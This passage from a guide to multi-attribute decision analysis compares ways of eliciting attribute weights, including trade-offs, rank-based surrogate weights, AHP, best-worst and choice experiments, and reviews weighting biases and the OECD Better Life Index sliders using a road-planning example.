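Keeney and Raiffa's method uses comparisons between options instead of ratings. The analyst describes two roads that save the same time. One costs £20m and prevents 10 injuries a year, while the other costs £10m and prevents 2. The planner prefers the safer road. The analyst makes that road gradually worse, lowering the number of prevented injuries, until she can no longer choose between the two. She stops at 7. Saving £10m is therefore worth as much to her as going from 2 prevented injuries to 7, which is five-eighths of the injury range:

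w_cost = 0.625 × w_injury.

Next, the analyst compares a road that prevents 10 injuries and saves 2 minutes with one that prevents 2 and saves 8, at the same cost. This time she considers the roads equally good when the first prevents 5 injuries instead of 10, so w_time = 3/8 × w_injury = 0.375 × w_injury. The weights sum to 1, so injuries get 1 ÷ (1 + 0.625 + 0.375) = 0.5, cost 0.3125 and time 0.1875. B ranks first with a score of 0.531, and a prevented injury is worth £2m, as her first answer implied.

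The analyst has to know which road the respondent prefers before he adjusts anything. He would have had to cut the cheaper road's cost below £10m to make it more attractive, and that is off the scale.

With n attributes, n − 1 such questions are enough, but each takes several rounds and some explanation. The analyst can check the answers by asking extra questions, such as how much the planner would pay to save 6 more minutes. Her two replies imply £6m, so if she says £9m, she needs to reconsider at least one answer.

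When money is one of the attributes, the analyst can take a shortcut and ask the person how much she would pay for each improvement, such as going from 2 prevented injuries to 10. This is pricing out, used here to set the weights.

People answering trade-off questions always see the range, and the weights must agree with prices because they are calculated from them. These are also the hardest questions to answer. They suit pounds, injuries and minutes, which vary smoothly, but not the appearance of a bridge. The calculation also depends on how value changes along each scale. Going from 2 prevented injuries to 7 counts as five-eighths of the range only if every prevented injury is worth the same. Swing ratings do not need this assumption, because they concern only the two ends of each scale.

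### Weights from a ranking

Some people will put the swings in order but refuse to go further. Surrogate weights are numbers that a formula calculates from such partial information. The planner's order is injuries, cost, time. All the weights that fit this order form a small triangle inside the weight space. Its corners, with the weights in that order, are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The rank-order centroid is the average of the corners. For N attributes, the one in position i gets

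wᵢ = (1/N) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/N).

With three attributes, the top weight is (1 + ½ + ⅓) ÷ 3 = 0.611, the middle one is (½ + ⅓) ÷ 3 = 0.278, and the last is ⅓ ÷ 3 = 0.111. Edwards and Barron used these weights in their SMARTER method. Several other formulas exist, all of which rescale the results to sum to 1.

| Formula | Before rescaling | Injuries | Cost | Time | Value of a prevented injury |
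|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | 1/i + … + 1/N | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 | £2.75m |
| Rank reciprocal | 1/i | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.182 | £2.50m |
| Sum reciprocal | 1/i + (N+1−i)/N | 0.522 | 0.304 | 0.174 | £2.14m |
| Rank sum | N+1−i | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | £1.88m |
| Equal ratio | each weight is 0.716 times the one above | 0.449 | 0.321 | 0.230 | £1.75m |

B wins under all five, but other weights also fit the planner's ranking. Weights of 0.5 on injuries, 0.45 on cost and 0.05 on time put A first, and weights of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 put C first. The formula gives one price out of a wide range, and she never named a price. An analyst who uses surrogate weights should at least show her the price and ask if it sounds right.

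In *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, Barron and Barrett (1996) compared three of the rank-based formulas and found all of them surprisingly good at identifying the best option, with the centroid the most accurate. *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems* (Lakmayer and Danielson, 2025) complicates this finding with simulations. In each simulation, a computer draws a set of "true" weights and a table of options, and finds the winner. It then checks whether a formula finds the same winner using only the order of the weights. Lakmayer and Danielson drew the true weights in two ways, one imitating people dividing a fixed number of points and the other imitating people rating each attribute freely. The table gives the percentage of simulated decisions in which the formula found the right winner.

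| Formula | 3 attributes, fixed total | 3 attributes, free rating | 12 attributes, fixed total | 12 attributes, free rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | 90.3 | 87.3 | 83.4 | 73.6 |
| Rank sum | 88.3 | 89.3 | 73.1 | 87.7 |
| Sum reciprocal | 89.3 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 81.8 |

(The simulations with 3 attributes had 3 options, and those with 12 had 12.)

The choice of formula hardly matters with three attributes, but with twelve the best formula depends on how people's weights are assumed to be distributed. The centroid does well when weights are drawn with a fixed total, because this spreads them evenly over the weight space and the centroid is their average. For three attributes, the average true weights were 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 with the fixed total. With free rating they were 0.52, 0.32 and 0.15, which is close to the sum reciprocal formula.

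Weights from real people can help decide between these assumptions. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* (Burk and Nehring, 2023) compares eight formulas with a large sample of weights that people had given in practice. The sum reciprocal formula came closest on all four measures, and an equal ratio of 0.716 did as well on three. The rank sum was generally next, and the centroid did relatively badly. This is good evidence of how people answer questions about weights, but weaker evidence of what they value, because their answers contain errors. Still, the sum reciprocal is a better-supported default than the centroid.

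The results improve if the planner gives a little more information, for example by placing the attributes on a five-step scale, with injuries on step 1, cost on step 2 and time on step 5. The analyst then uses the same sum reciprocal formula with the step in place of the rank and 5 in place of N, which gives weights of 0.541 for injuries, 0.351 for cost and 0.108 for time. When Lakmayer and Danielson left lopsided sets of weights out of their simulations with three attributes, this version gave the right winner 93% of the time on average, against 86% for the ranking alone.

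*Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* (Danielson, 2023) describes an older version that uses cards. People lay out one card per criterion from least to most important and insert blank cards where the gap in importance is large. An analyst then needs one more number to turn the cards into weights.

It may also be worth asking people for rough numerical weights. In *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, Jia, Fischer and Dyer (1998) simulated people whose ratio judgements were right on average but contained random errors. Under some conditions, those judgements still led to better decisions than ranks.

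### Comparing attributes in pairs

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), the planner picks the more important attribute in each pair and describes the difference in words, which stand for whole numbers from 1 to 9. "Equally important" is 1, "slightly more" is 3, "strongly more" is 5, "very strongly more" is 7 and "extremely more" is 9. She judges injuries slightly more important than cost, cost slightly more important than time, and injuries strongly more important than time.

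| | Injuries | Cost | Time | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.466 | 0.637 |
| Cost | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.258 |
| Time | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.405 | 0.105 |

The standard calculation finds the principal eigenvector of the table, which is the set of weights that is only scaled by a constant factor λ when the table is multiplied by it. With three attributes, the analyst can get the same answer by taking the geometric mean of each row (the cube root of the product of its three numbers) and dividing each mean by the sum of all three. With these weights, a prevented injury is worth £3.08m.

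Her answers are not quite consistent. If injuries count three times as much as cost, and cost three times as much as time, injuries should count nine times as much as time, but she chose 5. The consistency ratio measures this inconsistency. If her answers were fully consistent, λ would equal n, the number of attributes, but here λ is 3.039 and n is 3. The consistency index is (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1) = 0.019. Dividing it by 0.58, the average index for random answers about three attributes, gives a consistency ratio of 0.033. By Saaty's rule of thumb, a ratio of up to 0.1 is acceptable.

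The method suits people who would rather use words than numbers, and the extra answers provide a check on consistency. But the usual question leaves out the attributes' ranges, and the consistency ratio cannot detect this, because a planner who ignores the ranges in all her answers can still have a perfect ratio. Comparing n attributes requires n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 10 for five attributes and 45 for ten.

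The numbers assigned to the words are also arbitrary. One alternative, the balanced scale, assigns 1.5 to "slightly more" and 2.33 to "strongly more". If the planner gives the same answers on this scale, the weights become 0.478, 0.315 and 0.207, and the value of a prevented injury falls to £1.90m. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, gave some people the usual scale and others the balanced one. Both groups used the verbal labels about equally often, as though the numbers did not matter.

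Jafar Rezaei's best-worst method, published in 2015, cuts the number of comparisons. The planner first names the most and the least important attributes. She then compares the most important one with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important one, again from 1 to 9. This takes 2n − 3 comparisons for n attributes, or 17 for ten. The analyst then chooses the weights that make the largest gap between their ratios and her answers as small as possible. With three attributes the number of comparisons doesn't fall, because she answers the same three questions. The ratios of the weights are 2.37, 2.37 and 5.63, each 0.63 away from her answers of 3, 3 and 5. The weights are 0.625 for injuries, 0.264 for cost and 0.111 for time, so a prevented injury is worth £2.97m.

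Fewer comparisons give fewer chances to catch a mistake, and a poor choice of the best or worst attribute affects all the weights. With more than three attributes, several sets of weights can also fit inconsistent answers equally well. As with the AHP, the analyst has to add the attributes' ranges to the questions.

MACBETH, another method of this type, uses only verbal judgements. Its software checks them for contradictions and suggests the fewest changes that would remove them, according to Németh, Molnár, Bozóki and colleagues (2019), *Comparison of weighting methods used in multicriteria decision analysis frameworks in healthcare*.

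### Choosing between described options

An analyst can also work out weights from people's choices, without mentioning weights. Suppose the planner is comparing roads with the same journey time, and prefers one that costs £16m and prevents 8 injuries to one that costs £12m and prevents 6. She is willing to pay £4m more to prevent 2 more injuries, so preventing one injury must be worth at least £2m to her. If she then prefers the £12m road to one that costs £18m and prevents 8 injuries, preventing one injury must also be worth no more than £3m to her.

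Researchers apply the same idea to large samples in a discrete choice experiment. Each respondent sees pairs of described options and picks one from each pair. In a common version of the statistics, the probability of choosing road P over road Q is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(V_P − V_Q)),

where V adds up the road's outcomes, each multiplied by a coefficient. The analyst finds the coefficients that best fit the choices. Suppose they are 0.1 for each £1m saved, 0.2 for each prevented injury and 0.1 for each minute. The value of a prevented injury is 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = £2m. To get the weights, the analyst multiplies each coefficient by the attribute's range, which gives 1.0, 1.6 and 0.6, and divides by the sum. The results are 0.3125, 0.5 and 0.1875, the same as from the planner's trade-offs.

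Respondents see actual costs and injuries, so researchers don't need to explain ranges. Németh and colleagues judge the risk of bias to be low and the cost to be high. Most such studies have hundreds of respondents. Five attributes with four levels each make 1,024 possible options, so researchers show only a selection and often divide it among respondents. About 20 choices per person seems feasible without a loss of quality. The design can produce implausible options, such as a £10m road that prevents more injuries than any other. The analysis usually produces one set of weights for the whole sample, which doesn't suit a decision that a particular official has to answer for.

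PAPRIKA, a related method, produces a set of weights for each person. People choose between pairs of options, and the software skips any pair whose answer follows from their earlier choices or in which one option dominates the other.

Another variant asks people to score whole options and fits weights to the scores by regression. In von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), regression weights adjusted more to changes in the attribute ranges than direct ratios did, but still not enough.

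### When the same people use several methods

Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had 200 people weight attributes for choosing a nuclear waste site in the United States, using four methods: ratios of importance, swing weighting, trade-offs and pricing out. The trade-off answers were the least internally consistent. Pricing out gave weights unlike those from the other three methods, but closest to those that managers at the US Department of Energy had given. Ratio and swing weights were internally consistent and agreed fairly well with each other, but matched the managers' weights poorly. The researchers recommend trade-offs with careful, interactive questioning, alongside pricing out.

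How much this counts against swing weighting depends on whether other people's weights should be judged against the managers'. The agreement between ratio weighting and swing weighting is not strong evidence for either, since both methods require similar kinds of numbers and people may give similar answers to both.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen ran a larger test over the internet with 407 people, mostly students. Each participant named three jobs or careers they were considering, chose two to five attributes and scored the jobs. They then set weights by direct rating, swing weighting, trade-offs, the AHP and Edwards's SMART procedure, in random order. All five methods put the same job first for 69% of participants and gave the same full ranking for 56%. Some of this agreement may have been easy to reach, because a job that scores higher on nearly every attribute ranks first under almost any weights.

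The weights themselves differed more between methods. On average, direct rating, swing weighting and trade-offs gave the most important attribute about 1.2 to 1.6 times the weight of the next one. The AHP gave it nearly 4 times the weight with its usual scale, and a little over 2 times with the balanced scale. If the two attributes were injuries and cost, a ratio of 1.4 would imply a value of £1.75m per prevented injury, and a ratio of 3.8 would imply £4.75m.

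Trade-offs caused the most trouble. Of 373 people, 35 lowered the adjustable attribute to its worst level, which, taken literally, means that the other attribute is worth nothing. Only 36 people gave perfectly consistent answers, and all of them judged their attributes equally important. Participants also asked for worked examples, particularly for this method, and some had to imagine things like job security as a continuous scale. They had no analyst to help them, whereas Borcherding and colleagues recommend interactive questioning.

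In the same data, centroid weights, which are surrogate weights based only on the order of the attributes, gave the same winner as each of direct rating, SMART, swing weighting and trade-offs for 76% to 78% of the participants. Those four methods agreed with each other in 80% to 86% of cases. So for people choosing among three jobs, using full ratings instead of a ranking made only a modest difference to which job came out on top.

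Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen conclude that practitioners can use whichever method they like, provided they use more than one and look into the differences. That seems right if the aim is to find the best option on a short list. But if somebody will publish the trade-off rates or apply the weights to new options, the spread between £1.75m and £4.75m matters in itself, which is a strong reason to ask about trade-offs directly.

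### Choosing a method

The limits on numbers of attributes in this table are rules of thumb.

| Time available | Number of attributes | Stakes | Method | Questions for n attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few minutes per person | Up to about 10 | Low, and people can revise their answers | Direct rating, with the range beside each name | n |
| A few minutes, and people will give only an order | Up to about 12 | Low, or a first sift of a long list | Ranking of the swings, with sum reciprocal weights | About n − 1 |
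| Under an hour, with people who prefer words to numbers | Up to about 6, or 10 with the best-worst method | Moderate | Comparison in pairs | n(n − 1)/2, or 2n − 3 |
| Half a day with a group | Up to about 10 | Moderate to high | Swing weighting | About 2(n − 1) |
| Several sessions | More than 10 | Moderate to high | Swing weighting within families of attributes, then across them | About 2(n − 1) in total |
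| Several sessions with a skilled analyst | Up to about 6 | High, or somebody will reuse the trade-off rates | Trade-offs, with pricing out or swing weighting as a check | n − 1, plus checks |
| Months, with a research budget | Up to about 6 | High, and the public's values should count | Discrete choice experiment | About 20 choices for each of several hundred people |

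## Errors people make when they set weights

Researchers can't observe a person's true weights, so they find errors by looking for contradictions. They ask for the same weights in two ways and check whether the answers match, or they change something that should alter the weights and check whether the weights change. Most of these experiments used students and imaginary decisions.

### Ignoring the range

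Range insensitivity is the failure to change a weight enough when the attribute's range changes. After scheme D quadrupled the cost range, the planner had to count cost four times as heavily to keep the trade-offs implied by her equal weights. If she makes only a third of that increase, she counts cost twice as heavily, and her weights for cost, injuries and time become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. C still comes first, but B overtakes A, and the implied value of a prevented injury doubles from £1.25m to £2.5m.

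Respondents in experiments adjust their weights too little when the range of an attribute's values changes. Researchers measure this with a range sensitivity index, which is 0 if people don't change their weights at all and 1 if they change them as much as the theory requires. According to Monat's review of these experiments, the index averaged 0.34 in the work of von Nitzsch and Weber, with values from 0.17 to 0.75. In a 1976 experiment, students judged other students by their mid-term and final exam marks, and the judges' weights stayed the same however widely the marks varied.

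How much people adjust weights to the range depends heavily on how they are asked. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments. The index of range sensitivity was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-offs. He suggested that people take more account of the range when a question makes them compare amounts of different attributes. Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, similarly found that weights from the AHP and direct ratios responded much less to the range than weights from swings and trade-offs. Lin used a bottom-up version of the AHP, hoping it would reduce the problem, but concluded that it probably doesn't.

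People also make this error in real decisions. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) describes a wind farm study in which a stakeholder gave public acceptance seven times the weight of investment costs. Acceptance varied by only one point on a ten-point scale, while the costs varied by €117 million. These weights imply that the stakeholder would have paid more than €800 million for that point, which is hard to believe.

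It may be reasonable for people to keep the same weights when the range of options changes. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, concluded from two experiments that people have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights when the list of options changes. Work by Beattie and Baron, which Monat also reviews, fits this explanation. Five of their six experiments showed no effect of the range. The exception used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which respondents could not relate to anything they knew, so they had to rely on the range they were shown.

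*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than the other weights von Nitzsch and Weber tested. Even if a respondent has a sensible range in mind, the analyst can't use the weight without knowing that range. Swing and trade-off questions reduce the error. If a range changes later, rescaling the weight by arithmetic is safer than relying on the respondent to adjust it.

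### Giving more weight to whatever has more parts

Suppose the planners replace "serious injuries" with two attributes, serious injuries to people in vehicles and serious injuries to people on foot. The split doesn't change how safe the road is, so the two new weights should add up to the old one. People usually give them weights that add up to more, an error called the splitting bias.

*The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) reports an experiment in which people weighted three objectives described with three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail, whichever weighting technique they used. The effect was somewhat smaller when people judged whole options and the researchers calculated the weights from those judgements. Weber and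 colleagues think that spelling out an attribute makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind. All five experiments on this bias in a literature review by Marttunen and colleagues detected it.

Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen's *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* shows that dividing an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it, and can change the order of importance. This matters partly because many analysts work from the top down, asking for weights on broad headings and then dividing each heading's weight among its attributes.

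Marttunen and colleagues illustrate what they call the asymmetry bias with two headings, one containing two attributes and the other five, all seven equally important. The larger heading should get 2.5 times the weight of the smaller one. If a respondent instead gives each heading half the weight, each attribute under the smaller heading gets 0.25 and each under the larger gets 0.10.

People who divide weight among headings may forget how many attributes each heading contains. Marttunen and colleagues looked for this error in published environmental and energy decisions. In 23 cases, the headings had different numbers of attributes, and these cases included 103 sets of weights. In 71% of the sets, attributes under the heading with the fewest attributes had a higher average weight than those under the heading with the most. That alone does not prove an error, since a short heading may contain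 the attributes that matter most. But in about a third of the sets, the two headings had roughly equal total weights, as one would expect if people had made this error.

An analyst can prevent both biases by keeping the list short, giving the headings similar numbers of attributes, and asking some questions that compare attributes under different headings. Marttunen and colleagues suggest looking for attributes to cut when a list has more than 15. Reorganising the list is easy before anyone has set a weight, but afterwards it can look like an attempt to change the result.

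### Staying too close to equal weights

The equalising bias is a tendency to give everything similar weights. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that people start from an equal division and then adjust it too little. They turned this idea into a model for estimating and correcting the bias. In its simplest form, with n attributes,

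stated weight = a × (1/n) + (1 − a) × the person's own weight,

where a is the strength of the pull towards equality. If a is 0, people state their own weights, and if it is 1, they state equal weights whatever they think.

This also explains the splitting bias, because an attribute split in two starts with two of the equal shares instead of one. The table below is for a planner whose own weights are 0.4 for cost, 0.4 for injuries and 0.2 for time, with a = 0.4. In the last row, injuries are split into two equally important attributes, and each road has the same score on both.

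| | Cost | Injuries | Time | First place | Value of a prevented injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own weights | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | A | £1.25m |
| Stated, with three attributes | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.253 | C | £1.25m |
| Stated, with injuries split in two | 0.340 | 0.440 | 0.220 | B | £1.62m |

Her values are the same in all three rows, but each row puts a different road first.

An analyst who has both rows of stated weights can work back to the underlying weights. Splitting raised the equal share of injuries from 1/3 to 2/4, a difference of 1/6, so the total weight on injuries should have risen by a/6. It rose by 0.067, so a is 0.4. Subtracting a/n from each stated weight and dividing by 1 − a then recovers 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Real answers are noisier, and a may differ from person to person. The correction can also produce negative weights, which happens here for any stated weight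 below 0.133 when there are three attributes.

The evidence for a bias toward equal weights is mixed. Much of it comes from experiments in which people divide money or probabilities rather than set weights. Marttunen and colleagues examined 96 sets of weights for the main headings in ten real cases. The highest weight averaged 0.43 and the lowest 0.15, and only 5% of the sets were close to equal, so they concluded that the bias did not appear. But these results don't rule out the partial pull toward equal weights that Jacobi and Hobbs describe. Someone whose own highest and lowest weights were 0.55 and 0.05 might well state 0.43 and 0.15.

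Averaging a group's weights can also produce equal weights that no member holds. If one person gives injuries 0.8 and cost 0.2, and another does the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) argue in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that earlier researchers were wrong to infer individual biases from such averages. To find out whether members lean towards equal weights, an analyst has to look at each person's answers rather than the average.

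### Staying close to the first number

Anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting too little from it. Weighting methods provide starting numbers, since respondents work up from 10 points in Edwards's SMART procedure and down from 100 in swing weighting.

*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) reports that people tend to space their ratings in nearly even steps. The same person might rate four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 with SMART and 70, 80, 90 and 100 with swing weighting. Pöyhönen concludes that the ratings mostly express the order of the attributes' importance, although the weighted sum treats them as exact ratios.

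In the roads example, suppose the planner puts injuries first, cost second and time third. If she gives them 30, 20 and 10 points, the weights are 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167, and B ranks first. If she gives them 100, 90 and 80 points, the weights are 0.370, 0.333 and 0.296, and C ranks first.

Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, tested for anchoring bias with 146 university students in Tehran. The students weighted cost, time, pollution and comfort for a trip across the city by bus, rapid-transit bus, taxi or metro. Each student used SMART, swing weighting and the best-worst method, in random order. The best-worst method uses two reference attributes and has an anchor at each end. The table gives the average weights for the 84 students who named the same most and least important attributes each time.

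| Attribute | SMART | Swing | Best-worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.425 | 0.367 | 0.555 |
| Second | 0.304 | 0.292 | 0.240 |
| Third | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.144 |
| Least important | 0.065 | 0.119 | 0.061 |

The most important attribute has about three times the weight of the least important with swing weighting, more than six times with SMART, and nine times with the best-worst method.

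Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the best-worst method, which Rezaei devised, is the least biased. They rely partly on an earlier experiment by Rezaei in which people estimated quantities with known values, and both SMART and swing weighting overestimated the small quantities and underestimated the large ones. This is reasonable evidence that the starting number matters, but weaker evidence that the best-worst weights are right, because nobody knows the students' true weights and comparisons on a scale from 1 to 9 can themselves make weights steep, as they do in the AHP. Rezaei and colleagues had also predicted that the method would give important attributes more weight, but it gave the second most important attribute less weight than the other two methods did.

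Trade-off questions have no starting score, but the attribute an analyst builds them around can also act as an anchor. Analysts usually build all the questions around one attribute, as the planner's analyst did with injuries. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) expected that using the most important attribute this way would raise the weights of the most and least important attributes and lower the rest, and that using the least important would do the opposite. In their test on 336 people choosing an apartment, anchoring had a significant effect, and using both the most and least important attributes as references reduced it.

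The practical remedy is to start from both ends. With swing weighting, the analyst can ask the planner to rate the swings downwards from 100, and later ask her how many times bigger the largest swing is than the smallest. If the answers disagree, for example because she rated the smallest swing 80 but then said the largest was about three times as big, she has to decide which one she meant.

### Choosing by the most important attribute

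The prominence effect is a gap between what people choose and what they say is equally good. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) describes an experiment in which people considered two road safety programmes. One would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55m, and the other would leave 570 and cost $12m. Of those asked to choose, 67% picked the more expensive programme, which means paying an extra $43m to prevent 70 more casualties, or about $0.6m each.

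A second group saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that made the two equally attractive, a task called matching. Only 4% gave numbers that implied a preference for the more expensive programme. So most people in the first group valued a prevented casualty at more than $0.6m, while nearly everyone in the matching group valued it at less.

*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports experiments in which people favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose, or said how strongly they preferred one option, than when they gave money values or matched options by supplying a number that made them equal. Ratings fell in between. A plausible explanation, which these results support, is that people who have to choose look for a reason, such as "it saves more people", while people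 who have to supply a number think about amounts. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* offers a related explanation, that the main attribute counts for more when the task is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal.

The planner can contradict herself in the same way. In her trade-offs, she valued a prevented injury at £2m. Suppose she now has to choose between a £10m road that prevents 2 injuries and a £20m road that prevents 6, with the same journey time. Preventing the 4 extra injuries is worth £8m to her but costs £10m, so she should choose the cheaper road. If she picks the safer one, her choice implies that she values a prevented injury at £2.5m or more.

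Discrete choice experiments have the same problem, because respondents may give the main attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they answer trade-off questions. Neither weight is obviously right, so an analyst can ask both kinds of question, show the planner the two weights and let her decide between them.

### Do people have weights to find?

These errors could mean that people have stable weights that poorly designed questions distort. Beattie and Baron took this view, describing "true" weights that stay the same across contexts, perhaps for moral reasons. Or people may have no weights until asked, and then construct them from whatever the question provides. Tversky thought the main evidence for this second view was that logically equivalent questions produce systematically different answers.

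The prominence effect is the hardest result to explain on the view that people have true weights. If errors were only random noise around those weights, people who chose between options and people who adjusted one option to match another should have erred in both directions about equally often. Range insensitivity is easier to explain, since a stable weight attached to a familiar range would produce it.

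Marttunen and colleagues mention people who refuse in principle to trade nature for money, and who may therefore pay little attention to the amounts involved. Their weights can look like range insensitivity when they reflect a refusal to trade, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

The two views have different consequences for anyone who treats a user's weights as that user's values. On the stable view, a stated weight is an imperfect measurement of an underlying one, so it makes sense to average several answers, estimate the bias and correct it with a formula like the one above. On the constructed view, there is no underlying weight to recover, and the formula only replaces the user's answer with the analyst's. The weights can still belong to the user, but only if she has seen what they imply and accepts it. Riabacke and colleagues similarly describe decision analysis as a way to help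 people's judgements develop towards a consistency that they want, instead of taking their first answers as fixed.

The evidence best fits the view that people's preferences are partly settled. People usually know what they want more of, often know which changes matter most to them, and sometimes have firm limits. The exact ratios are much less settled, so five methods can yield very different weights for somebody choosing a job and still put the same job first. Splitting an attribute can change even the order of the weights. It is reasonable to accept the user's ranking of the swings unless a check contradicts it, and to treat the trade-offs implied by the weights as provisional until she has reviewed them. Weights set by moving sliders for thirty seconds, without seeing those trade-offs, are weak evidence about a user's values.

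### Whether feedback helps

Analysts usually hope to remove these errors by explaining them, pointing out contradictions and asking again. Pöyhönen reports an experiment in which people who understood the method better showed less bias, but the groups were small and she calls the results very preliminary. There is better evidence for changing the questions, including the work on trade-offs. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* describes an experiment in which 320 people had to find the level halfway in value between two others. The analyst's starting point changed their answers, and the effect shrank when the researchers used starting points at opposite ends or none at all.

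Sun and colleagues review research on anchoring and find that warning people about the bias or paying them to be accurate often has a limited effect, while changing the task works more consistently. The splitting bias seems especially hard to prevent. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested instruction and training with local residents and university students in a real case about regulating a lake and river system. Marttunen and colleagues cite this as one of two studies in which the bias appeared even though people had been told to avoid it. Some of the students treated the task as a calculation with a right answer.

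Those students illustrate a weakness of consistency checks. Someone can remove a contradiction by adjusting whichever number is easiest to change, and end up with consistent weights that don't reflect what she cares about. Feedback can also become another anchor, because a planner who sees that her weights imply £1.56m per injury may simply accept that figure. An analyst can avoid this by asking her for a price before showing her the implied one.

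There is little research on real decisions. In *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000) were surprised that nobody had reported these biases in applications, and suspected that analysts had not looked for them. Marttunen and colleagues have since found signs of some of them in published cases, but their data could not show whether feedback would have helped. Checking for contradictions is still worthwhile, because a contradiction shows the analyst which weight to ask about again.

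### Checks for any set of weights

1. Ask for a price in real units, such as pounds per prevented injury, and compare it with the price the weights imply.
2. Halve one attribute's range and ask for its weight again. If the answer stays the same, the respondent was probably weighting the attribute's name.
3. Merge two related attributes, or split one, and see whether their combined weight changes.
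4. Under each heading, divide the total weight by the number of attributes. If the averages differ a lot, ask the respondent to compare two attributes from different headings directly.
5. Look at the raw ratings. Even steps such as 100, 90, 80 suggest that the respondent gave an order, so check at least one ratio.
6. Repeat one question from the opposite end of the scale, or with a different reference attribute.
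7. Offer a choice between two options that the weights score almost equally. A strong preference for either one means that some weight, or some value score, is wrong.
8. Recalculate the ranking with each of the conflicting answers. If the winner changes, go back to the respondent before using either set.

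## Designing a tool in which users choose the weights

In an adjustable ranking, the user moves sliders, and the software converts their positions into weights, applies the weights to stored value scores and sorts the options. The designer has already set the rest of the calculation, including the attributes, the data, the ends of every scale, the rule for combining scores, the formula that converts slider positions into weights, and the default weights, which the tool shows before the user changes anything.

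### The Better Life Index

The OECD's Better Life Index has a slider for each of its eleven topics. Each slider runs from 0 ("not important") to 10 ("very important") and starts at 5. The OECD divides each rating by the sum of all eleven, so every topic starts with a weight of 5/55, or 9.1%. If a visitor who cares far more about education than about anything else moves the Knowledge and Skills slider to 10 and leaves the others at 5, the weight of that topic rises only to 10/60, or 16.7%.

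| Slider positions | Weight on Knowledge and Skills | Weight on the other topics |
|---|---|---|
| All at 5 | 9.1% | 9.1% each |
| Knowledge and Skills at 10, the rest at 5 | 16.7% | 8.3% each |
| Knowledge and Skills and three others at 10, the rest at 5 | 13.3% | 13.3% for three, 6.7% for seven |
| All at 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% each |
| Knowledge and Skills at 10, the rest at 1 | 50% | 5% each |

Even with one slider at its maximum, the other ten topics hold five-sixths of the weight. Raising three more topics lowers the weight on education, even though its slider hasn't moved. A visitor who rates every topic "very important" gets the same ranking as one who never moves a slider.

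The website draws each country as a flower, which gives users some feedback. A petal's length shows how well the country does on a topic, its width shows the user's weight for that topic, and the stem's height shows the total. Even so, Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto (2018), in *What matters the most to people?*, acknowledge that users never face a trade-off directly and may not realise that their ratings are relative. In their view, the advantage of ratings is that they are easier to give than prices for things nobody buys.

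Users cannot change some judgements with the sliders. The gender wage gap always makes up a third of the score for work and job quality, and the minimum–maximum scales used to calculate the scores are also fixed.

### What 130,000 users chose

Users can share their weights with the OECD, and by December 2017 about 130,000 had done so. Balestra and her colleagues converted each person's ratings, which ran from 0 to 5 at the time, into shares of that person's total. In OECD countries health had the highest average weight, followed by life satisfaction, education and work-life balance. Safety, the environment, housing, jobs, income, community and civic engagement had noticeably lower averages.

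Men gave more weight to income than women did, while women gave more to community and work-life balance. Older users gave more weight to health, safety, housing and civic engagement than younger users did. Users in Europe gave the most weight to health, and those in North America gave the most to life satisfaction.

These differences are small. Among the 27,242 responses from 2014 that the researchers analysed in most detail, men gave income about 0.6 percentage points more weight than comparable women did. Gender, age, region and conditions in the user's country together explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in the weight on any topic. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, but ready-made weights for "women over 55" would still fit few women in that group.

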